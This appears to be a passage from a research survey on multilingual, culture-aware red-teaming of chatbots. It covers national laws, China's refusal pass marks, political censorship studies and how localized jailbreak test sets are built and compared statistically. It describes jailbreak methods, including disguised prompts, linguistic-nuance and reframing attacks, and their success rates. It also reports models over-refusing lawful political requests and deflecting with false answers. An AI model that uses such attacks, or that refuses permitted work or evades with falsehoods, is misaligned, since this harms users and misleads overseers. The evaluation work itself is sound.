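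Some results count against a cultural explanation. The logic method and the template don't depend on the kinds of appeal that persuade people, yet their ranking changed with the language. The apparent strength of authority in Indian languages came mostly from one model, whereas a cultural difference should have appeared in several. The Spanish prompts were all translated from English, so the role-play results in Spanish could reflect either a cultural difference or attacks that lost force in translation.

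## What changes when the law differs

Legislatures in different countries disagree about harm, just as raters do. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph denying the Holocaust. A German who published it could go to prison, while an American could publish it freely. If a tester counts an attack as successful whenever publishing the answer would be a crime, the same answer from the same model to the same prompt is a success under German law and a failure under American law.

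### Speech that some countries punish

| Speech | A law against it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly using Nazi symbols | German Criminal Code, section 86a | 3 years in prison |
| Publicly denying or playing down the Holocaust | German Criminal Code, section 130(3) | 5 years in prison |
| Insulting the king | Thai Criminal Code, section 112 | 15 years in prison |
| Insulting the Prophet Muhammad | Pakistan Penal Code, section 295-C | Death |

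In the United States, the First Amendment generally protects all four, unless the speaker makes a real threat or incites imminent lawbreaking. But it restrains the government, not companies, so an American developer can still forbid its chatbot from denying the Holocaust. Most English test sets apply rules written by companies or researchers, so their attack success rates don't measure how often a model produces unlawful text.

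Some test sets include local crimes. Choi and colleagues count Holocaust denial as a harm type only for Germany, so a model that writes such material raises its attack success rate for Germany but not for the United States. A test set like this needs updating when the law changes, as it did in Ireland in 2018, when voters removed the offence of blasphemy from the constitution.

Applying a law to an answer is harder than looking the law up. Section 86a has exceptions for art, research, teaching and news reporting, so a chatbot can describe a swastika flag in a history lesson. The German offences in the table also depend largely on publicity or distribution, so a private answer to one user may break no law until the user posts it. The tester has to choose whether to judge if the answer itself is unlawful or if publishing it would be a crime.

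A legal criterion can also be narrower than an ordinary one. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) discusses a call for violence against "German potatoes", a slang term for ethnic Germans. One provision of section 130 applies only if a statement attacks people in a listed way, targets a protected group and could disturb the public peace. The statement meets the first two conditions but, on the paper's reading, not the third, because Germans are the majority in Germany and face no realistic threat of exclusion. It is therefore not punishable under that provision, though it might be under another. A judge model looking for calls to violence would probably mark it as harmful.

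### One European Union, many criteria

European Union law reduces these differences but does not remove them. A 2008 Framework Decision requires member states to criminalise certain racist and xenophobic speech. *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (2020) explains that the decision leaves the meaning of "inciting hatred" to national courts. *Right-wing German Hate Speech on Twitter* (2019) quotes a finding by the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19 that European countries apply their hate speech provisions inconsistently.

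The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 sets rules for how online services handle illegal content but mostly doesn't define what is illegal. Under Article 3, content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of any member state, as long as the national law complies with EU law. A post can therefore be illegal in Germany and legal in another member state. The Act was written with platforms and search engines in mind, and it is less clear how far it covers what a chatbot writes.

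Anyone calculating a single attack success rate for the EU would have to decide whether an answer counts as a successful attack when it is unlawful in the user's own country, in at least one member state, or in all 27. Each choice could give a different rate for the same answers.

### Similar rates, different failures

Suppose a tester collects 200 answers from a chatbot and asks lawyers to check each one under two countries' criminal codes, A and B.

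| | Unlawful under B | Lawful under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful under A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Lawful under A | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The attack success rates under code A and code B are similar, at 30% and 25%, but many of the unlawful answers differ. Of the 80 answers that are unlawful in at least one country, only 30 are unlawful in both. If the developer fixed every answer that broke code A, the rate under code B would fall from 25% to 10%, because 20 answers would still break code B.

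The two codes also overlap more than chance would predict. If they were unrelated, we would expect about 15 answers to break both (30% of 50), but 30 do. Cohen's kappa between the two codes is 0.375, well below the 0.66 that Choi and colleagues found between their judge model and native speakers.

The two rates alone don't determine how many answers are unlawful in both countries. With 60 unlawful answers in one country and 50 in the other, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 50. The share of answers unlawful in at least one country could therefore be anything from 30% to 55%, and a company that releases one model in both countries would want to know the actual share.

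Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) come fairly close to this comparison in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*. They used court judgments from China and the United States to write 5,747 requests for help with unlawful acts, covering 269 types of offence. A judge model checked whether each answer gave any help. The table shows the share of safe answers for five models.

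| Model | Chinese cases | American cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 57.2% |
| o3-mini | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B (without reasoning) | 71.7% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 82.7% | 84.9% |

GPT-4o has the same rate in both columns, but the requests are different, so the match doesn't show that it fails in the same way under both legal systems. The ranking also depends on the country, with Gemini 2.5 Pro much safer than o3-mini on the Chinese cases and slightly less safe on the American ones.

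A safe answer doesn't show that a model knows the law. Llama avoided helping in more than 80% of cases but correctly named the type of legal risk in only 0.1% of the Chinese cases and 3.4% of the American ones. It may have refused because the requests sounded bad, and that cue would be missing from a request that sounds innocent but is a crime in one country.

No published study seems to have scored the same set of model answers under several countries' laws, so the invented table has no real counterpart and nobody knows how large the overlap usually is. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) compares the hate speech laws of three countries, including Greece, but it does so to detect hate speech in people's writing.

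*CourtGuard* (2026) describes a judge model whose instructions have a blank for the legal text. The model must decide only whether an answer violates that text, ignoring ethics and company policy. A tester could run the same 200 answers through it once with German law and once with Thai law.

Lawyers in each country would need to check the verdicts. In a 2026 German competition, models classified social media posts by whether they broke sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, which cover insult and defamation. One entry, *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), found that models did better when the prompt contained concrete legal knowledge. If a judge model has more of this knowledge about German law than about Thai law, part of any difference between the German and Thai attack success rates will come from the judge model.

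### China's numerical test

China has gone further than most countries in turning its rules into a test with pass marks. Regulations from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launching publicly. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

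The Chinese national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets out the method of assessment. It took effect in November 2025 and lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, harming the national image |
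| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, region, gender or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy |
| Failing the needs of specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

Much of this would fit in an American test set. The main differences are in the first group, which includes threats to the socialist system and the national image as well as terrorism and pornography.

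A company builds three banks of test questions covering every language its service supports, and updates them at least once a month. Testers then draw questions at random.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Questions drawn | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Must refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Must not refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

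With the smallest samples allowed, a service can give 100 bad answers to the general questions and still pass. It must also refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in the second bank, and it can refuse no more than 15 in the third.

The standard builds on TC260-003, a technical document that the standards committee published in February 2024. That document already had the three question banks and the same pass marks.

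The pass marks are precise, but two companies' results are hard to compare because each company can write its own questions. The standard sets only their number and coverage. The 90% mark also applies to the general bank as a whole. Each of the 17 risks in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, so a service could fail all 150 questions on three risks, including separatism, and still pass, because it would lose only 7.5% of a 2,000-question bank.

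Because of the third question bank, a model can't easily pass by refusing everything political. The bank's questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. Under the standard, a model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. Chinese regulators therefore also test for over-refusal, which most of the safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed don't do.

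China and other countries disagree about which questions a model should refuse. Suppose 100 prompts ask for help organising a peaceful protest in Beijing. A Chinese tester might put them in the must-refuse bank as threats to social stability, while a tester in Sweden might use them as harmless requests in a test of over-refusal. A model that refuses 96 of them would pass the first test with a score of 96% but have an over-refusal rate of 96% on the second. A model could do well on both only if it behaved differently depending on where the user was.

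### How often Chinese and other models refuse

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. The questions came from events that China had censored on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. When the questions were in Chinese, the refusal rates of the four Chinese models were 10% for ChatGLM, 32% for Ernie Bot, about 36% for DeepSeek and 60% for BaiChuan. The other five models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

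All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but language made much less difference than the country the model came from. The gap between Chinese and other models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so Chinese models don't simply refuse more of everything. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, was also the only one of them released before the 2023 regulations took effect. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but one model is weak evidence, and Pan and Xu stress that their study can't establish the cause. Another limitation is that seven of the nine models date from 2023.

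Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled experiment with newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in a fictional place |
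|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the Chinese models' 62-point gap. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

The Chinese models refused requests to help mobilise people more often (59.7%) than requests that only expressed a view (32.6%). They even refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors removed posts that could bring people together more consistently than posts that criticised officials.

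Nearly all of the American models' 22.9% comes from requests to organise people. The published averages imply that these models refused about 45% of such requests when the setting was China. American law gives no reason for these refusals. They may serve to protect users from arrest, or they may reflect associations between China and political risk learned from the training data. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and a refusal can agree with a country's law without being caused by it.

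The same study found no reliable evidence that Chinese models are more cautious than American models about harmful political requests in general. Their extra caution was 18.4 points greater on political requests than on other harmful ones, but a difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

When the researchers repeated the petition experiment in Chinese, the gap between Chinese and foreign settings fell by 42 points. Much of the resistance had shifted from refusal to deflection, such as recommending official channels. The models deflected in 23.0% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2.2% in English. A test that counts only outright refusals would therefore make these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are. China's standard has the same weakness because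 it limits refusals in the third bank but not evasive answers.

Some evasions are worse than a refusal. In Pan and Xu's study, one Chinese model's output identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. An over-refusal test would count this false response as compliance.

Strict political refusals don't make a model hard to jailbreak. Liu and colleagues took requests for help with abuses such as election manipulation and rewrote the ones that Chinese models had refused in English. With up to 64 attempts per request, they got the models to comply with 74.5% of the refused requests, although they describe these results as preliminary. The American standards agency NIST reports that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8%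 for American models. The DeepSeek model also repeated false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives more often than the American models did.

One government may require model behavior that another considers a defect. NIST found that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese and 7% in English. *Guided Intelligence*, a report from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who build on Chinese models struggle to remove this political slant. The agency worries that Europeans could encounter it in a chatbot without knowing that the underlying model is Chinese.

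### Whether models notice local laws

A model can follow a country's law only if it can identify the user's country and has accurate information about the law there. The language of a prompt is a poor guide to the user's country. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) finds that this language influences which country's institutions a model's answer is based on, and that a fluent, plausible answer can be about the wrong country. A Pakistani in Lahore who asks in English about criticising religion might get an answer that is correct for London but would be dangerous to follow at home.

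Choi and colleagues tested the second separately from the jailbreaks in their study. For each of ten countries, they wrote 25 scenarios in which a user is about to break a local law without realising it. The laws concern insults to the monarchy, blasphemy, photography, drugs and online speech. The legal problem is a small detail in a longer request, such as a plan for a trip, and the model passes if it points the problem out.

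The ten widely used models detected the legal problem 56.3% of the time on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro (82.4%) and Claude 4.6 Opus (82.0%) did best, while Grok-4.20 (30.8%), Mistral Large 3 (14.4%) and Llama 4 Maverick (8.7%) did far worse than the rest. Without those three, the average is about 73%.

The models detected legal problems more easily than the study's other cultural problems. They detected only 31.5% of symbolic taboos, such as unlucky numbers and colours. Choi and colleagues suggest that this is because laws appear more explicitly in training documents.

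Models sometimes miss problems that they can recognise when asked directly. Across all the legal and cultural scenarios, they recognised 83.2% of the problems when a short question raised them directly, but only 49.9% when a longer request contained them. The longer requests differed in other ways too, so placing the problem inside a longer request may not explain the whole drop. The language of the prompt made almost no difference on average in seven countries, where the models noticed about 47.5% of the problems whether the scenario was in English or the local language.

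These figures are weak evidence about attack success rates because the user means no harm and the model's mistake is failing to give a warning, not giving an unlawful answer. The judge also checked only whether the model recognised the problem, not whether it described the law correctly.

*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers more countries, with 2,342 questions based on cultural norms and laws from 50 countries. Answers are scored on whether they are appropriate, accurate and complete. The questions differ from country to country, so the scores are as hard to compare as Choi and colleagues' attack success rates.

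*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) takes its harm categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. It has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, including political categories from Chinese rules. It is useful for finding gaps in a company's own list of harms. But a model's overall score rises when it refuses prompts in any category, whoever wrote the rule. A model could improve its score by refusing something that only one government forbids, which an American user would experience as over-refusal.

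*CrossLex* (2026) asks models about 55 legal issues in China, California and Germany, and includes wrong answer options that apply one place's rule to another. It can measure whether a model confuses legal systems, but not whether the model would help someone break the law. *SafeLawBench* (2025) does test safety against legal standards, but it relies mainly on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong, and acknowledges that laws elsewhere differ significantly.

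### Laws that conflict with human rights standards

Even if a model could correctly identify the law in every country, its developer would still face a hard choice about whether the model should follow it. Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code, which punishes insults to the monarchy, is valid law, but United Nations human rights experts have repeatedly called for its repeal. The developer would have to decide whether the model should write an essay criticising the king if a Thai user asks for one.

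People who favour following local law point out that a company has to obey the law where it operates, and may face fines or a ban if it doesn't. A ban would deprive users of the whole service, including everything unrelated to the monarchy. The user is also the one who might go to prison for posting the essay. A developer that ignores Thai law will apply some other standard, most likely one that a few people in California chose. Thais have no vote on that standard, and many would object to it on other subjects too.

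Opponents reply that a valid law isn't necessarily legitimate, especially where citizens have little power to change it. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may restrict speech only by law, for certain purposes and as far as necessary. The UN committee that monitors the treaty said in 2011 that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with it. A chatbot that follows such laws may also enforce them more thoroughly than the police could, because it can refuse every user in private before the text is written.

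Human rights standards do not settle every case. The same UN committee said that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the treaty, which seems to count against bans on Holocaust denial. Yet in 1996 it had upheld France's conviction of a Holocaust denier, and the European Court of Human Rights generally refuses to protect such speech. The treaty also requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, which the United States accepted only with a reservation for free speech. So someone would still have to interpret human rights for a model that followed them instead of national law, much as building ScopeBench required deciding which norms are universal.

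The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights tell companies to comply with the law and, where it conflicts with human rights, to look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. For a chatbot, that could mean applying a restriction only in the country that imposes it, keeping it as narrow as the law allows and telling the user why the answer is missing. A Thai user could still learn what section 112 says and why people criticise it. This approach rules out the invented biography of Liu Xiaobo, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write the essay.

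Testers can leave the argument unresolved, but they have to say which standard they used. They could report both the share of answers that would be unlawful in Thailand and the share of refusals that human rights standards would not justify. A developer that moved towards one side of the argument would then see the other side's figure rise.

### The New Delhi commitment

Governments have not agreed on any such test. The closest thing to an international promise is the nonbinding commitment to multilingual evaluation in the 2026 New Delhi Frontier Model Voluntary Commitments, from the India AI Impact Summit.

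Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil society groups and helped run a meeting on the subject at the summit, welcome the commitment but fear it could become a box-ticking exercise. They cite Microsoft research that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one multilingual benchmark. They want developers to test models in the settings where people will use them. A chatbot that gives reproductive health advice in Tagalog, for example, would be tested on questions about care in the Philippines, including the social barriers patients face there, and not just on any Tagalog questions.

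They also want independent evaluators and regular publication of detailed results. Some companies already give outside researchers access to their models, but the companies choose the researchers.

A company could keep the promise without checking any answer against national law, because a test in one language can cover countries with different laws. A Spanish test would cover Spain, Mexico and Argentina. An English test would cover the United States, where insulting a prophet is protected speech, and Pakistan, where it can carry the death penalty.

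## How culture-aware test attacks are designed and transfer is tested

An evaluator testing a chatbot for Korean users needs requests that someone in Korea might make and a fair way to compare the results with those from other countries. These aims conflict because a realistic request that depends on Korean housing customs has no exact American counterpart, while requests that fit both countries equally well reveal little about harms specific to Korea.

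Research teams have built culture-aware tests mainly by searching for local harms, adapting foreign requests by hand, filling templates from lists of local references, or inviting the public to submit attacks.

### Searching for local harms

Choi and colleagues started with five broad harm categories, such as criminal activities. Each category has five subcategories shared by all ten countries and five specific to each country. To find the country-specific ones, a model with web search looked up each country's laws, social problems and documented incidents, and proposed ten candidates per category. A second model checked them against five quality criteria, and the two models repeated the process up to three times until seven candidates had passed. Two native speakers then rated those candidates, and the five with the best average rank went into the test set.

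Jeonse fraud is one of the Korean subcategories under criminal activities. A translated American list of frauds would not contain it.

Models then wrote 16 candidate base requests in the local language for each subcategory. Another model selected the best four, and the native speakers chose three of those. One of the Korean requests openly asks for help cheating tenants out of their jeonse deposits, in the terms that Korean landlords and tenants use.

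Two native speakers judged whether each request fit its subcategory, whether a native speaker could plausibly have written it, and whether a model that complied would produce harmful content. A "no" from either of them removed the request. They also scored from 1 to 5 how specific the request was to the country. Pairs of annotators gave the same yes/no answer 93% to 98% of the time, depending on the question, but agreed only moderately on how country-specific the subcategories were (weighted kappa of 0.49).

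This left 150 base requests per country, which the automated attacker turned into 450 disguised prompts, one for each of the three probe models.

The jailbreak set has no harmless counterparts, but some could come from the requests about protecting oneself from a harm, which annotators had to reject under the third question. For example, a tenant might ask how to check that a landlord can repay a jeonse deposit. This request would pair well with the harmful one because it uses the same vocabulary, and a model that refuses it fails to help the people whom the fraud threatens.

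### Adapting requests that already exist

Lee and colleagues had people do the whole adaptation. They took 739 pairs of adversarial and harmless prompts from an earlier English test set, and their own red-teamers wrote another 496. Native Korean speakers translated the prompts and adapted them to Korean culture without AI tools. Reviewers then checked that each Korean institution was a suitable replacement and that the intent had not changed. The translators also adapted the scoring questions, so a question about Groom Lake, an American military site, became one about Korea's Anheung test site.

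This method gives the evaluator the most control, because each request has the same intent in both languages and settings. But it starts from American requests, so jeonse fraud would appear only if a translator chose it to replace an American housing scam. The two scams differ in the sums at stake and in how they work.

*How I Aligned Your Model* automates the adaptation with templates. In the library example, a template might be "Who is the [role] in [title]?". Filling the first blank with "murderer" makes a forbidden question, and replacing that word with "detective" makes a harmless question to pair with it. The title can be that of an English or a Korean novel.

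The study's models took local names from a "cultural card" for each language, which lists groups, organisations, events, concepts and institutions. One model wrote the cards and another checked them. Each template has two paraphrases, and each of the three versions is filled in five ways, so one request can produce 15 harmful prompts in each language. The researchers turned 200 requests into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

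Jeonse could enter such a test only if an English request had a blank for a housing arrangement and the Korean card listed jeonse. Tasawong and colleagues used a similar method for part of their Southeast Asian test set. A model inserted a country and a local item into a fixed instruction, then paraphrased the result three times. CAGE, as Lee and colleagues describe it, also has a language model do the adaptation.

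### Open contests

Zindi, a website for data science competitions, and the GSMA, an association of mobile network operators, held an open contest in March and April 2026. *Final Scores Are Live* (meganomaly, 2026) reports that 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks, of which 4,216 entered the final benchmark. The organisers first removed incomplete entries and near-duplicates. Models then scored the rest for quality, and the organisers kept only attacks that reliably reproduced the harmful answer.

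Many attacks dropped out for reasons such as missing information or copying, so the 10% survival rate is not an attack success rate. No such rate exists yet for any model. *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*, from tech.africa, notes that the published material contains test cases but no results.

The contest was cheap, but in exchange the organisers gave up control over coverage. Zindi's *The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge* (2026) lists $5,000 in prizes, or about $1.19 per attack kept, excluding the organisers' costs and the time of everyone who won nothing. In GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, Swahili makes up a third of the attacks and the eight largest languages together make up 95%, leaving about 210 attacks for everything else, including ten more languages.

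Zindi also assigned each language a target model. Swahili had one model, while Zulu and Afrikaans shared another with 0.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A difference between the Swahili and Zulu attacks could therefore come from the target models. Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo shared a model, so comparisons among those three are more reliable.

Test designers can invite experts instead of holding an open call. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) used adversarial queries written by 155 African specialists in fields such as healthcare. A nurse may know which false medical advice people would believe, whereas a contestant in an open call has reason to write whatever earns points.

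### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore has run two regional exercises with invited experts, and the rules of each affected its results. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from IMDA, the country's technology and media regulator, describes the first. Before testing, experts from nine countries each supplied at least ten examples of bias and voted on which kinds mattered most in their own country. India added caste to the organisers' list, and South Korea added physical appearance. Vietnamese participants noted that age bias in Vietnam is often against young people.

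The participants then asked ordinary questions and flagged biased answers. Annotators accepted 67.2% of the flagged answers in regional languages and 49.2% of those in English, which IMDA treats as a sign of weaker safeguards outside English. The gap is weak evidence for that because the percentages are shares of flagged answers, not of all attempts. Also, each country's own annotator judged the regional answers while people affiliated with IMDA judged the English ones, so the difference could come from the annotators alone. IMDA calls the findings indicative and notes that participants gave different prompts to different models.

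The second challenge, in January 2026, avoided both problems. IMDA (2026) had more than 80 experts from 14 countries attempt the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. In each task, they tried to make a simulated app reveal a hidden code. An attempt succeeded if the code appeared, so nobody had to judge whether an answer was harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

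| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding intent in linguistic nuances | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Exploiting how the app processes text | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Social and cultural appeals | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Reframing the task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

Changing the language more than doubled the success of one type of attack, hardly affected another and made social appeals less successful. Practice could explain some of these differences, because the same people attempted the same tasks twice. The clear success criterion also narrows what the test measures, so an app that protects a code in Korean may still help with jeonse fraud.

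### Ordinary questions with local risks

*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tests models without an attacker. Teams in six Asia-Pacific countries started from local laws, religions and customs, and wrote short English questions to go with pictures. In one example, a user shows a picture of a clock and asks whether to give "this" as a gift. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds like "attending someone's funeral", so a model that approves has given safe but culturally inappropriate advice. The raters therefore judge safety and appropriateness separately.

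The teams translated each question by hand into one or two local languages, for a total of 6,448 prompts. An evaluator can keep the picture and country the same and compare a model's answers in Singaporean English and Malay. Comparing countries is harder because each has its own questions. For Korea, a team could show the model a jeonse contract and ask whether to sign it. That would test whether the model protects a tenant, but a bad answer would not count towards an attack success rate because the tenant isn't attacking the model.

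### Cost, control and realism

The table compares the four main routes. The cost column is a rough guide to how much skilled human work each one takes.

| Route | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then native selection | Moderate: two qualified annotators per country, plus models | Low between countries, which have different requests | High for the harms; models write the requests and disguises |
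| Expert transcreation | High: trained translators and reviewers for every prompt | High: one intent in both languages and settings | Natural wording, but the harms come from the original country |
| Templates | Low per prompt, even in 60 languages | High while the wording stays fixed | Uneven: depends on the lists and on which requests have room for a local name |
| Open contest | Low prize money, but a lot of filtering | Low: participants choose the harm and the method | People's own ideas, influenced by the scoring and the target models |

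An evaluator who wants to test transfer probably needs to combine the first two methods, using search to find harms such as jeonse fraud and then translators to make the controlled versions.

### How these tests can go wrong

A model asked for typically Korean harms may return clichés about Korea. Choi and colleagues had native speakers make every final selection partly to prevent this, but the ranking introduced a different bias. Annotators gave the top specificity score to harms with no equivalent elsewhere, so the country-specific half of the test favours distinctive harms over common ones. That half covers unusual Korean crimes well, but it is a poor guide to how often Koreans ask for each kind of help. All the annotators also had university degrees, so they may know little about harms such as scams aimed at migrant workers.

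Local experts can also see bias where there is none. In Singapore's first challenge, a participant flagged a model for suggesting cities in Bihar to a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. IMDA thought penalising the answer might be unwarranted, because many people in India look for a partner from their own region.

Adaptation can change a request's intent. Safety experts checked prompts in 11 of the 60 languages in *How I Aligned Your Model* and rated them about 4.4 out of 5 for both naturalness and cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened request still read as harmful. A model that refused only the disputed 35% of "harmless" prompts would have a measured over-refusal rate of 35%, even though the experts considered none of those prompts harmless. Translating a prompt back into English, as Lee and colleagues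 did, catches many changes of meaning but can't show whether the Korean prompt sounds natural.

The African contest kept only attacks that reliably worked on their target model, so the success rate on that model should be close to 100% however safe it is in general. Zindi also required an English version of every prompt, but nobody selected those versions for success. They would probably do worse on the same model even if language made no difference, because some of the original attacks will have depended on their exact wording. To compare languages fairly, testers need to select attacks in the same way in both, using models that are not in the final test.

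Published prompts can also help attackers. The African contest's rules put its data under an open licence. Choi and colleagues also released their data under an open licence, with a content warning and a statement of intended use, but a warning won't stop someone who wants to misuse the prompts. Publication also lets developers train on a test, after which a low attack success rate may only mean that the model has seen those prompts. Evaluators can reduce both risks by publishing the harm categories, the scoring rules and the harmless prompts, and giving the attacks only to vetted researchers, but then fewer people can check the results.

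### A design that can test transfer

A study of whether attack success rates measured in English hold in Korean would start with harms from both countries. An American team and a Korean team would each propose requests, and translators would produce all four combinations of language and setting wherever a fair local counterpart exists. Telephone scams exist in both countries, so requests about them can be written in all four versions. Jeonse fraud has no close American equivalent, so those requests would be set only in Korea and written in both Korean and English. Comparing the two versions would show how language affects the success rate for that harm, but the study would make no claim about the effect of setting.

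The attacks need the same balance. If red-teamers refine every attack in English, translation may weaken it, as seems to have happened in Lee and colleagues' Korean test. Red-teamers should therefore have equal time in each language, and translators should work in both directions. Each harmful prompt also needs a harmless counterpart in every version, including the two versions about jeonse.

Some requests should serve as anchors, meaning they are about equally hard to refuse in every language for equally safe models. Without anchors, an evaluator can't tell whether a model is less safe in Korean or the Korean prompts are harder. Zhang and colleagues chose their 40 anchors based on the test results. They dropped prompts that models almost always or almost never answered safely, because these reveal little about differences, and kept those whose results differed least between English and the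 other languages. They describe this as a heuristic. It would be safer for bilingual experts to nominate anchors before the test, and for the researchers to check them on models excluded from the main analysis.

Native speakers should judge the answers, or at least a large sample in each language. If Americans judge only the English answers and Koreans only the Korean ones, the evaluator can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the judges or the models. Both panels should also judge some of the same answers in translation. If the Korean judges are stricter on those, the evaluator can adjust for that when comparing the rest.

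Testers should send each prompt to the model several times, as Zhang and colleagues did, to distinguish a request the model always refuses from one it refuses seven times in ten.

### Predicting a language that the test left out

The most direct test of transfer is to predict the results in one language from the results in others. Zhang and colleagues did this for each of their languages in turn. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of all pairs of one unsafe and one safe answer in which the unsafe answer had the higher predicted risk.

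Suppose the library hides six Korean answers and predicts the risk that each reveals an ending.

| What the chatbot did | Predicted risks |
|---|---|
| Revealed the ending | 60%, 30% |
| Kept the secret | 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% |

Pairing each revealed ending with each kept secret gives eight pairs. The prediction puts seven in the right order and gets one wrong (30% against 50%), so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. By coincidence, Zhang and colleagues' average for the hidden languages was also 0.875. Their statistical model reached 0.940 when no language was entirely hidden from it.

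The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. The average predicted risk in the table is 30%, close to the actual rate of 33%. If the library halved every prediction, the average would fall to 15%, but the AUC would still be 0.875. A study of transfer should therefore also report how far the predicted attack success rate is from the measured one.

A stricter test would use only English results to make predictions and would include local requests with no earlier results, such as jeonse fraud. The AUC would probably be lower, because Zhang and colleagues' predictions could use results for the same requests in nine other languages.

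### How many prompts it takes

Small tests can't detect small differences between languages. If *p* is the attack success rate and each language has *n* independent prompts, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two rates is about

1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With an attack success rate of 30% and 450 prompts in each language, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two languages is 1.96 × √(0.42/450), or about 6 percentage points. A smaller measured difference could easily be due to chance.

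But the 450 prompts in Choi and colleagues' test set may not be independent, because they are three disguised versions of each of 150 base requests. A model that complies with one version is more likely to comply with the others. With *m* versions and a correlation of *r* between their results, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For three versions and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the 450 prompts give only as much precision as 225 independent ones, and the margin rises to about 8.5 points. The 0.5 is an assumption, and a real study should estimate the correlation from its own data.

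Even these margins are optimistic for planning, because a test with a 6-point margin will miss a true difference of exactly 6 points about half the time. The table shows how large the true difference must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time.

| Prompts in each language | Margin of error | Detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 450 independent | 6.0 points | 8.6 points |
| 150 requests in three versions | 8.5 points | 12.1 points |

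To detect a 5-point difference that reliably, an evaluator would need about 1,320 independent prompts in each language.

Using the same requests in both languages reduces the margin of error for the difference between them, because a request that is hard to refuse in English is often hard to refuse in Korean too. If results for 450 matched requests have a correlation of 0.5 between the two languages, the margin falls from 6 points to about 4.2. Repeating prompts helps much less. If ten answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8, they give only as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent answers, so extra money is usually better spent on new requests.

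Testing whether the effect of language depends on the setting takes more prompts than measuring that effect in one setting, because it compares two differences. With 450 independent prompts in each of the four versions, the margin of error is 8.5 points. Reducing it to 6 points requires halving the variance, which takes 900 prompts per version.

In Choi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4's attack success rate was 40.4% in the United States and 45.3% in Korea. This 4.9-point difference could be chance, because its margin of error is about 6.5 points even if all 450 prompts are independent. Grok-4.20's rise from 3.1% to 38.9% is far too large to be chance.
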